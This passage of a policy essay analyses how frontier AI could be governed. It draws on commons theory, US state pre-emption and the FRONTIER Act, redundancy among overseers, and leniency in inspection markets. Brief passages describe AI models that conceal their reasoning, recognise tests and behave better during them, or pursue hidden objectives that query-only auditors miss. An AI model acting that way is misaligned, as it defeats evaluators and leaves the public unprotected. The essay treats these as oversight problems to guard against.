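In a fishery, the people who make the rules also suffer if the rules are bad. People who catch too many fish this year will catch fewer next year. With a frontier model, the developer gets most of the revenue, and people who never dealt with the company may bear the worst harm.

Fishers also know one another and expect to meet again, whereas the people affected by a frontier model are mostly strangers spread over many countries. The developers come closer to Ostrom's groups, because there are only a handful of them, their staff move between companies, and they will deal with each other for years. They could probably reach the kind of agreement the students did, but the students were protecting their own money. If the students could have passed the losses on to people outside the room, talking might have helped them take more.

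Users of a commons can monitor it with little effort. A farmer waiting for a turn to use irrigation water, for example, notices if a neighbour takes too long. AI companies are harder to monitor because outsiders can't see which models a company is running internally, and the company's own staff may misread a model that conceals its reasoning. Overseeing them therefore requires someone to get access and pay for the checks.

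Graduated penalties work only when the first offence is survivable, as it is with many AI harms. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice will do it repeatedly, and a regulator can begin with a warning. That approach fails for a model that helps to start a pandemic. Clear boundaries are also hard to draw around an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw the copies that people have already made.

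The findings apply best to the use of AI in a particular field. Chalmers argues in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* that the knowledge needed to govern AI in cancer medicine comes from oncologists using it with patients, so a central regulator could not have gathered it in advance. Medical bodies already exist, and their members have to live with the results. A reader of the essay raised the fair objection that fishers want to keep using the fishery, whereas taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe because the cars threaten their jobs. A profession's judgment is most useful when its members can benefit from a good tool and be harmed by a bad one.

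### Who sets the boundaries?

Chalmers directs most of the essay at groups such as the AI Now Institute, which, Chalmers says, want to move authority from companies and regulators to the communities that AI affects. It is often unclear who belongs to such a community, or who decides. The people who attend its meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals, and an organised minority can take over. To build their own small AI models, communities would need shared computing facilities, technical standards and someone to rule on data disputes. Chalmers argues that voluntary agreement can't supply these because the communities lack the money, skill and legal authority.

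On this view, decentralisation works only within a framework that sets boundaries and can step in when local bodies disagree or fail. Cosmos Institute's example is the irrigation canals around Valencia, where associations of farmers share out the water within each canal and a water tribunal above them settles disputes between communities. The tribunal has met every Thursday outside the cathedral for at least five centuries. For AI, Chalmers would leave most questions about use to professions and similar bodies. States, acting together where necessary, would handle the security of frontier models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

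Defenders of polycentric governance can accept all this and still deny that the framework has to be a single authority. Valencia's farmers elect their water judges, one for each canal, so the upper layer answers to the lower one. Late in her life, Elinor Ostrom also argued that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global climate treaty, because they would try different methods and learn from them. Chalmers agrees, and opposes a single set of rules for breaking the power of the AI companies.

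The climate comparison has a weakness. Emission cuts add up, so a city that cuts its emissions helps even if its neighbours do nothing. Keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because if four companies guard their model weights well and a fifth does not, a thief can steal the fifth company's. Parallel efforts can still produce better security methods, but someone must be able to require the fifth company to use them.

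Chalmers also concedes that no number of local institutions can undo the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. Local institutions can still put pressure on those companies by influencing whether their products are bought and used. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use a tool it considers unsafe, and a procurement officer could decline to buy the tool. This pressure works on products that companies want to sell, but much less on models they keep for internal use.

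The same problem appears internationally. Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) analyses AI as a case of regime complexity, in which several international bodies have overlapping mandates. Maas offers no single blueprint and sees advantages in the overlap, since polycentric governance lets institutions experiment, learn from one another and reflect a world with many centres of power. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, praises the book for showing that global AI governance already has a structure to build on, but calls its view of the overlap "glass-half full". Most of the rules are non-binding, and the UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while at least a hundred countries had joined none.

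Chesterman's main objection is that Maas pays too little attention to power. A few companies, based in a few countries, decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Governments can still constrain them, as the United States has done by restricting exports of advanced chips. But in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, and only "called on" technology companies to respect the same rights. Counting institutions can therefore make the world look more polycentric than it is. A forum is not a centre of decision-making about frontier AI if it can't bind developers or the states able to constrain them, though it may be a useful place to exchange ideas.

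### The American dispute over pre-emption

The United States has competing centres of decision on AI, because state legislatures can bind developers and Congress can override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, as saying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Lasting pre-emption would most likely have to come from Congress.

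The classic argument for leaving states free to set their own policies is that they can serve as laboratories. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. State laws on frontier AI seem to fit this argument. California and New York required developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois added outside audits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law that adopted and expanded the audits. Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC* that the draft would nationalise a model the states were still working out.

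So far, however, Congress has borrowed the states' ideas without seeing their results. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before the original's main duties had taken effect.

Comparing states may also reveal little about rules for developers. A company usually trains one model and releases it nationwide. If California requires a safer model, people in Texas get it too, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. The risk doesn't stay in one state either, contrary to Brandeis's assumption. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's sponsors called many of the state efforts serious work but argued that AI's risks cross state lines. Rules for using AI are easier to compare. If one state lets software renew prescriptions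 and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to patients.

The cost of the patchwork of state AI laws is uncertain. The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI, and notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate does not measure what companies spend on complying with conflicting laws. Frontier developers so far face three state laws, which are similar, rather than fifty different audit systems,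 which would be a real burden.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. It would create federal duties for frontier developers, including outside verification for the largest. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of Section 9.

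| What a state law does | Under section 9, as introduced in July |
|---|---|
| Makes developers disclose how they test for and manage catastrophic risks | Displaced |
| Requires outside audits or verification of that work | Displaced |
| Makes developers report safety incidents to the state | Displaced |
| Regulates how hospitals, employers or other users apply AI | Stays, if it puts no duties on developers over training, testing or release |
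| Protects children from harms arising from AI | Stays |
| Applies to businesses generally, without targeting AI developers | Stays |
| Governs the state's own purchase and use of AI | Stays |
| Protects employees of AI companies who report dangers | Appears to stay, since it falls outside the three areas |

The line between developing and using AI roughly matches the evidence about where local oversight works best. But the section on incidents reaches further, covering incidents that involve any AI model and developers of any size, while the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier models. Unless one of the exceptions applied, a state could lose the power to demand incident reports about smaller systems without any federal agency gaining that power.

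States would keep a part in enforcement, because their attorneys general could choose to receive audit reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. When presenting the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described this as one standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This protects against a Justice Department that does nothing, but less so against one that sues and then settles cheaply, because a federal case would put a state's case over the same violations on hold. It also wouldn't help if the standard itself were wrong, because no state could adopt a better one in the three areas. The June draft would have ended pre-emption after three years, but section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date.

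On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version that would turn section 9 into "floor" pre-emption, under which states could go beyond the federal rules but not below them. The full text has not appeared. A floor would let states correct a federal standard that was too weak, but not one that was too strict or that measured the wrong thing. It would also leave companies with some of the patchwork they object to. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective, which could be difficult if, for example, a state demanded faster incident reports than the federal law but defined incidents more narrowly.

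American pollution law is a compromise between one rule-maker and fifty. The Clean Air Act lets California set its own standards for new cars if the federal government grants a waiver, and other states may copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, and the federal regulator has a rival. But California still needs federal permission, and in 2025 Congress passed resolutions cancelling three of its waivers.

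## When a second overseer catches what the first misses

California and the federal government both regulate car emissions, so Americans pay two sets of officials to do much the same work. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning that more than one part does the same job so that one can catch or make up for another's failure. In government the word is usually a criticism. Doran (2011) reports in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that most scholars who have written about duplicate federal programmes want fewer of them. More than a dozen federal agencies, for example, share responsibility for food safety, and in 2011 the government was running 82 programmes to improve teacher quality.

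The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He borrowed his argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had wanted to build a dependable computer out of vacuum tubes that often failed. Von Neumann proposed giving the same input to several identical machines and accepting whatever answer most of them produced. Spare parts were an old idea, but Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) explains that the new idea was a system that could detect errors and so put its spares to use, which could make the whole more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's further point that this need not cost much, because each extra part adds a fixed amount to the bill but divides the chance of failure.

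Landau thought the same was true of public agencies. If every task belongs to exactly one office, the organisation chart looks tidy, but the whole job fails if any office does. If a job has 100 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole job goes right only about 37% of the time. An office with no rival may also not know it is doing badly. Acquisition Talk's example is the US Defense Department, which paid an average of over $400 million per rocket launch until SpaceX showed a launch could cost less than $100 million.

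Jonathan Bendor developed the theory in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book about overlapping public transport agencies in American cities. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Bendor's illustration of a car with two brake circuits, each of which fails one time in ten. Both fail together one time in a hundred, and if the car has a third circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand. These figures hold only if any one circuit can stop the car and the circuits fail independently, but overseers often meet neither condition.

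### Combining the verdicts

Suppose each overseer of a technology passes 20% of the dangerous products it examines and blocks 10% of the safe ones. If a product needs approval from all of them, a dangerous one gets through only when they all miss the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) with two overseers and 0.8% with three. The overseers work like Bendor's brakes, since any one of them can stop the product.

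Now suppose that approval from any one overseer is enough. A dangerous product stays off the market only if every overseer catches it. Two overseers both catch it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36% of dangerous products get through. With three overseers, about 49% get through. Adding the third overseer makes the public less safe, even though it is as competent as the others. This is what happens when a company can go forum shopping.

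Requiring every overseer's approval also keeps more safe products off the market. One overseer alone blocks 10% of safe products. Two overseers both approve a safe product 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they block 19%.

| Who must approve | Dangerous products passed, if errors are independent | Dangerous products passed, if half of each overseer's misses have a common cause | Safe products blocked, if errors are independent |
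|---|---|---|---|
| The only overseer | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 10% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Either of two | 36% | 29% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 37% | 0.1% |

Whether a second veto is worth having depends on how common dangerous products are and how much harm they do. If 100 of every 1,000 products are dangerous, a single overseer passes 20 of those and blocks 90 safe ones. A second overseer with a veto cuts the dangerous products on the market from 20 to 4 but raises the safe ones blocked from 90 to 171. The second veto is worth having if the products are AI models that might help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if they are chatbots that teach French.

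Majority voting, which was von Neumann's rule, passes fewer dangerous products and rejects fewer safe ones than a single overseer does. It also takes fewer than three examinations on average, because the third overseer is needed only when the first two disagree. With these error rates, they disagree on 32% of dangerous products and 18% of safe ones. But a majority still passes one dangerous product in ten, so the rule suits technologies for which the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful.

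Overseers in different countries usually follow none of these rules, because each decides only for its own market. An overseer that catches a mistake therefore protects only the people in that market. Canada's drug regulator allowed the sedative thalidomide to be sold in 1961, while Frances Kelsey at the FDA was holding up the American application by repeatedly asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. Within months, doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects. Kelsey's caution protected most American families but not Canadian ones, since neither regulator had to act on the other's doubts.

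Legislators rarely choose how overseers' verdicts will be combined. Doran argues that most duplication in Washington is an unintended result of how Congress works. Its committees have overlapping jurisdictions, each wants programmes of its own, and other members find it hard to amend what a committee proposes. Such overlap may still improve reliability, but nobody has checked whether the agencies can veto one another or whether they depend on the same information.

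### Errors with a common cause

In a common-cause failure, several overseers fail together because they share a method, a source of data or an incentive. Suppose each overseer still misses 20% of dangerous products, but half of those misses come from a faulty test that they all use. The test lets 10% of dangerous products past every overseer, and each overseer independently misses one in nine of the rest. If two overseers must both approve a product, they pass the 10% that the test misses plus about 1% that they both happen to miss. A third overseer removes most of that last 1%, but adding more overseers who use the same test cannot bring the total below 10%. Halving the number of dangerous products that the test misses would reduce the total for two overseers to about 6%.

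Common causes of error have the opposite effect when a developer needs only one approval. If two overseers tend to make the same mistakes, the developer is less likely to find a lenient one, so they pass 29% of dangerous products instead of the 36% they would pass if their mistakes were independent.

Aviation has good examples because aircraft depend heavily on backups. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The crew restarted them and landed safely. The industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. Downer also describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down when the software produced too large a number, and the identical backup computer did the same milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011, the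 same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and left the same seals out of each.

People who rely on double-checking tend to assume that their checkers won't both make the same mistake. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes a petty officer on a nuclear-powered ship who complained that nobody trusted his work. His supervisor replied that everyone makes mistakes, but that the chance of two attentive experts making the same one at the same time is close to zero. Checking has surely contributed to the excellent safety record of the US Navy's reactors, but the supervisor's estimate is much more doubtful.

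In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption. They had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more than independent errors would have produced. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Downer similarly concludes from research on how engineers work that separate teams with the same training and the same statement of the problem tend to arrive at similar designs. Different designs still help, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

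Checking different kinds of evidence works better than checking one kind repeatedly. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, since whatever disrupts one instrument may not affect the others. Similarly, one overseer can test the product, another can inspect the developer's records, and a third can track what happens to users after the sale.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into those with a common external cause, such as volcanic ash, and those in which one failure causes another. Oversight fails in the second way when one overseer relies on another's mistaken verdict. European officials had largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, under an agreement meant to spare manufacturers duplicate examinations. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators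 around the world had approved the aircraft, but few had examined the faulty flight-control system themselves. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and then Europe grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator conducted its own review before letting it fly again.

### Challenger and the two kinds of error

Landau wrote mainly about one kind of failure, in which a job doesn't get done. An agency deciding whether to launch a spacecraft can fail in two ways, by launching an unsafe one or by holding back a safe one. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

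Once both errors count, "more redundancy" is no longer clear advice. Giving more people a veto prevents unsafe launches but causes needless delays, while giving a project more routes to approval reduces delays but allows more unsafe launches. An agency therefore has to decide which mistake it can better tolerate, and politicians often refuse to accept either. *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* discusses a later book in which Heimann compared NASA with the FDA during the AIDS epidemic, when patients could die from taking a bad drug or from waiting for a good one.

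Landau and Chisholm blame the Challenger disaster on a drive for efficiency. During the Apollo programme, NASA developed alternative designs side by side, and an office outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. To keep the shuttle within budget, managers cut tests and removed duplicate work. After the accident, newspapers reported that NASA had cut its quality-control staff by 70%.

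This history supports Landau's theory, but Landau and Chisholm go too far in writing that the policy change virtually guaranteed the loss of Challenger. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and three astronauts had died in a ground fire in 1967, when Apollo's independent checks were in place.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. One NASA official protested, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The company's managers first backed their engineers and then changed their minds. Engineers later testified that they had felt pressed to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. Reversing the burden of proof this way makes it more likely that an unsafe launch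 will go ahead and less likely that a safe one will be delayed, even if the same people have the same evidence.

Several levels of management had to approve a launch, so NASA formally used the strictest rule, under which any one of them could block it. But each level depended on what the level below passed up, and the official who made the final decision never heard about Thiokol's warning. Adding another approver above that official would have given almost no protection against this danger, though it could have delayed safe launches. A way for the engineers to report directly to that official would have helped more.

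### When overseers react to one another

Unlike a car's brake circuits, people and agencies may slacken when they have a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) builds this possibility into a mathematical model in which a political leader, or "principal", decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose which policies to pursue or how hard to work, and their policy preferences may conflict with the leader's.

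In this model, redundancy can help the leader when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the leader's aims, since that agency would have done much of the job anyway. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others. In the earlier example, if each overseer's miss rate rises from 20% to about 45%, two overseers who must both approve will miss about as many unsafe products as one careful overseer, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. They would probably still block more safe products than the one careful overseer.

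Ting also finds that a leader may not need a second agency if the leader can take the job away from the first. The threat of replacement can therefore partly substitute for a rival when there is only a single authority. But the threat is weak if nobody else has the skill to take over, or if the leader can't tell that the agency is failing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case against redundancy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less secure.

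The first is common-cause failure, including failures that the extra parts cause. An extra guard, for example, might be working for the terrorists. Downer illustrates the problem with aircraft engines. Suppose that each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, that the plane can fly on one engine, and that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. A single-engine plane is lost on 10% of flights. Two engines reduce this to 2.8%, but three raise it to 3.0% and four to 3.9%, because each added engine can also explode. With far smaller probabilities, Boeing used the same reasoning to conclude that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with more. Extra overseers can also add danger. If each evaluator of an AI model keeps a copy of its weights, each copy gives thieves another place to steal them from.

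Sagan's second reason is shirking, which happens when people take less care because they believe somebody else will catch the problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis probe, which crashed in 2004 because of upside-down switches. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. NASA's investigators later found a different problem. Reviewers had put too much trust in a design inherited from an earlier spacecraft, and engineers had skipped a test that would have exposed the mistake. These findings fit common-cause failure at least as well as shirking. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a hundred reviewers were lazy or shared a false belief. The remedies differ, since using fewer reviewers might reduce laziness but would not correct a false belief.

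The third is overcompensation, in which people offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He interprets the Challenger disaster the same way. Each joint had a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold stiffened both. Thiokol's managers dropped their objection to the launch after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

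Challenger is a less clear example than the aspirin caps. Since 1982, NASA had stated in its own list of critical parts that the second ring could not be relied on as a backup. The managers were therefore trusting a protection they largely didn't have, rather than wasting a real one. In AI, overcompensation would mean a company training riskier models, or checking them less carefully, because it expected outside testers to find any problems.

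Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that Sagan's effects are real and asks how large they are. In one of Sagan's calculations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and is still about 85% with ten. If the reduction is only 5%, five guards are more than 99% effective. There were no public data to show which assumption was right.

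Extra guards can also make each guard better. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay if there were more of them. A larger force can post people in pairs, so no traitor is ever alone at a critical point. A traitor who would be disastrous in a force of five may hardly matter in a force of twenty.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Yellman thought that the pitfalls had been exaggerated. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found that common-cause failure could make hiring more guards backfire, and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the site more exposed to common-cause failure. The simulation was built mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show that they are consistent with each other but not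 how strong the effects are at a real plant. Bunn suggested measuring the effects. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks, and researchers could compare how forces of different sizes perform. The guards know that these are exercises, which probably hides some shirking, but even imperfect data would be better than choosing between two formulas.

### How independent are AI evaluators?

Suppose a developer, a government institute and a private evaluator all test a new AI model and none finds a serious danger. The extra reassurance people should take from the third report depends on what the three testers have in common.

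Two overseers may share a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. If it omits a dangerous skill, everyone who uses it will miss that skill. Private variations on the same benchmark help only a little if they rest on the same idea of what danger looks like. A model that can recognise a test and behave better during it is a more serious common cause of failure, because it could mislead every evaluator who judges the model only by its behaviour.

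Overseers may also work under the same terms of access. The developer usually decides which version of a model outsiders see, for how long, and whether they can examine its inner workings. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. One experiment with four teams is thin evidence, but it suggests that ten evaluators with the fourth team's access might all miss what one with better access would find.

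Third, two evaluators may share a tool, since evaluators increasingly use language models to write test questions and grade the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. The study did not look at safety evaluations, so the figure may not carry over, but it suggests that two evaluators can't assume their graders are independent just because they bought them from different companies.

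Evaluators still have good reason to share methods, because people make faster progress when they can see one another's work, as in Polanyi's jigsaw. But sharing can improve each evaluator while causing the group to miss more dangers. Two evaluators who each independently miss 20% of dangers together miss 4%. If both adopt a better method that misses 12%, and they miss the same dangers, they together miss 12%. To reduce this risk, evaluators could publish their methods but keep some tests of their own, or agree that one will concentrate on a model's behaviour and another on its internals.

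Bunn's advice to collect data from exercises would work here too. A government institute could plant 100 known flaws in a set of models and ask two evaluators to search for them separately. If each missed 20, and about four of those were the same, their errors would look independent. If 11 were the same, about half of each evaluator's misses would probably have a common cause, and hiring a third evaluator of the same kind would be nearly a waste of money. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the evaluators would know there were flaws to find, so the results would probably overstate how well they do in ordinary evaluations.

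## Competition between overseers, and who chooses and pays them

Two evaluators that use different tests can still fail together if both depend on the same company for work. When firms choose and pay their own overseers, the entry of another overseer can also change how carefully all of them inspect. Economists have measured this effect in car testing and looked for it in credit ratings. A group of economists also tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat.

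### Leniency and reputation

Competition can make overseers more lenient in four steps:

1. The law requires firms to get a certificate, and each firm chooses and pays the overseer that issues it.
2. A firm gains from passing whether or not it deserves to, since failing means repairs, delays or fines.
3. The people whom a false certificate would harm can't tell careful overseers from careless ones, or have no say in which one the firm hires.
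4. Firms move to lenient overseers, and strict overseers have to relax or lose business.

The result is a race to the bottom, in which overseers lower their standards one after another to win or keep business. This can happen without bribes, and the overseers may all wish it had never started. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) shows this with a model of two car-inspection stations.

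A numerical version of their model might have two stations that share 300 cars and charge $20 for each. A station that passes cars it should fail may lose its licence, and that risk costs it the equivalent of $5.50 per car. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 200 of the cars. The honest station keeps the other 100, which are mostly in good condition and whose owners like the shorter queue. Ignoring other costs, a station earns:

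| | If its rival is honest | If its rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| By being honest | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| By being lenient | $2,900 | $2,175 |

Each station earns most when both are honest. But a station that expects its rival to be lenient earns more by being lenient too. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or lenient, it earns slightly more on average by being lenient, about $2,538 instead of $2,500. A company that owned both stations would stay honest because drivers would have nowhere else to go, although an employee might still take bribes.

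Reputation can give overseers a reason to be careful even when the firms they oversee choose and pay them. A certificate is often valuable to a firm only because other people trust it. If investors demand higher interest from a company whose credit rating comes from a careless agency, the company has a reason to hire a careful one. An overseer that cheats for one client then risks losing its income from all the others.

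Competition can strengthen or weaken this mechanism. An overseer might expect $10 million in future profit from its reputation and stand to lose all of it if anyone exposed a false certificate. With a 2% chance of exposure, a false certificate costs the overseer $200,000 on average, so it should refuse to issue one for any client whose business is worth less than that. A rival that takes half of the future profit cuts this cost to $100,000, which makes cheating more tempting. But if the rival also examines the overseer's work and raises the chance of exposure to 10%, the cost rises to $500,000.

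Competition is likely to favor accurate overseers when the people who rely on a certificate soon learn whether it was accurate, know who issued it, and can reject certificates from overseers they distrust. It is likely to favor lenient overseers when the law treats every licensed overseer's certificate alike and the harm falls mostly on others. Emissions tests for cars are close to the worst case. The driver wants to pass, any licensed garage's certificate will do, and other people breathe most of the exhaust.

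### Car inspections in New York and Chile

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. Many also repaired cars, which was worth far more to them than the tests. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

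Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%, so one more rival led a garage to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. They estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

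Two findings suggest that the higher pass rates came from cheating, though better repairs in busy areas could also raise them. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when other test facilities were nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

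The best clue that competition encouraged cheating is that it raised the pass rate for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but the car's computer then reports that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for the older cars and only one for the newer ones, so this trick worked better on the older cars.

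New garages reacted to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. The new garages had few regular customers and could not offer a low introductory price, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. But new garages with no rival nearby were slightly stricter than established ones, so inexperience or bad character doesn't explain the difference.

Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Counting only rivals within two blocks also misses a lot of competition. Almost half the garages had no rival that close, but most drivers will go further than two blocks for a pass.

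Chile provides a better test because its transport ministry decides how many inspection stations each area has. Companies bid for ten-year concessions, and the winning bid sets the inspection price. Between 2015 and 2024, the ministry brought a new competitor into 13 local markets outside Santiago. Barahona and colleagues analysed over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. They used licence plates to compare the same car's results at the same station before and after a rival arrived.

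About 90% of cars passed the emissions test at existing stations before a rival station opened, and about 95% passed afterwards, so the failure rate roughly halved. The share passing the whole inspection, which also covers brakes, lights and steering, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Pass rates began to climb about six months before the new station opened, probably because the existing stations were already trying to keep their customers.

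Most of the increase came when a town went from one station to two, which could explain why the effect in New York was so small. If most garages in an area are already lenient, one more rival can't make them much more lenient. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has more than 40 stations, they also found almost no effect. Thomas Hubbard's earlier research in California supports this explanation. State officials there rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did, but a nearby rival raised a garage's pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points.

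Ministry officials were already visiting the stations about once a week without warning, checking the machines and sometimes following a car through the whole inspection. But they could rarely tell whether anyone had manipulated a result, and in ten years the ministry ended only three concessions because stations had issued certificates without inspecting the vehicles.

Drivers got little in return for the leniency, apart from speed. Inspections became 26% shorter, from an average of 25 minutes, which could mean better service or less careful work. Stations with a new rival were no cleaner, and their machines broke down just as often. Road accidents did not increase, even though more cars were passing the safety checks. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and either repair them later or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to fix their exhaust, so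 false emissions certificates may do more harm than false safety certificates.

The evidence on air quality is weaker than the evidence on pass rates. Fine-particle pollution increased by about 20% after a competitor arrived, but this estimate comes from only seven markets with new competitors, and the estimated effect drifted back towards zero after two years. It also looks too large, because the same economists calculate that competition has raised vehicle emissions by only 31% even in Santiago, and vehicles are just one source of fine particles.

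The pass-rate result has limits too. The ministry mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, so it did not choose the 13 markets at random. The estimates are also smaller and less precise without a separate long-term trend for each station. Still, following the same cars at the same stations rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that better cars began arriving.

### Credit ratings

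Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Investors who use the ratings can eventually check them against whether borrowers repaid, so concern for reputation is more likely to keep agencies accurate than it is in car testing. But regulators have written ratings into rules about which bonds banks and funds may hold. A borrower may therefore want a high rating even if investors don't fully believe it.

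For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business. Fitch, a much smaller competitor, grew quickly from the late 1990s, partly by buying other agencies. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared corporate ratings across industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller share of the market. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting which companies would default. One explanation is that a third competitor reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

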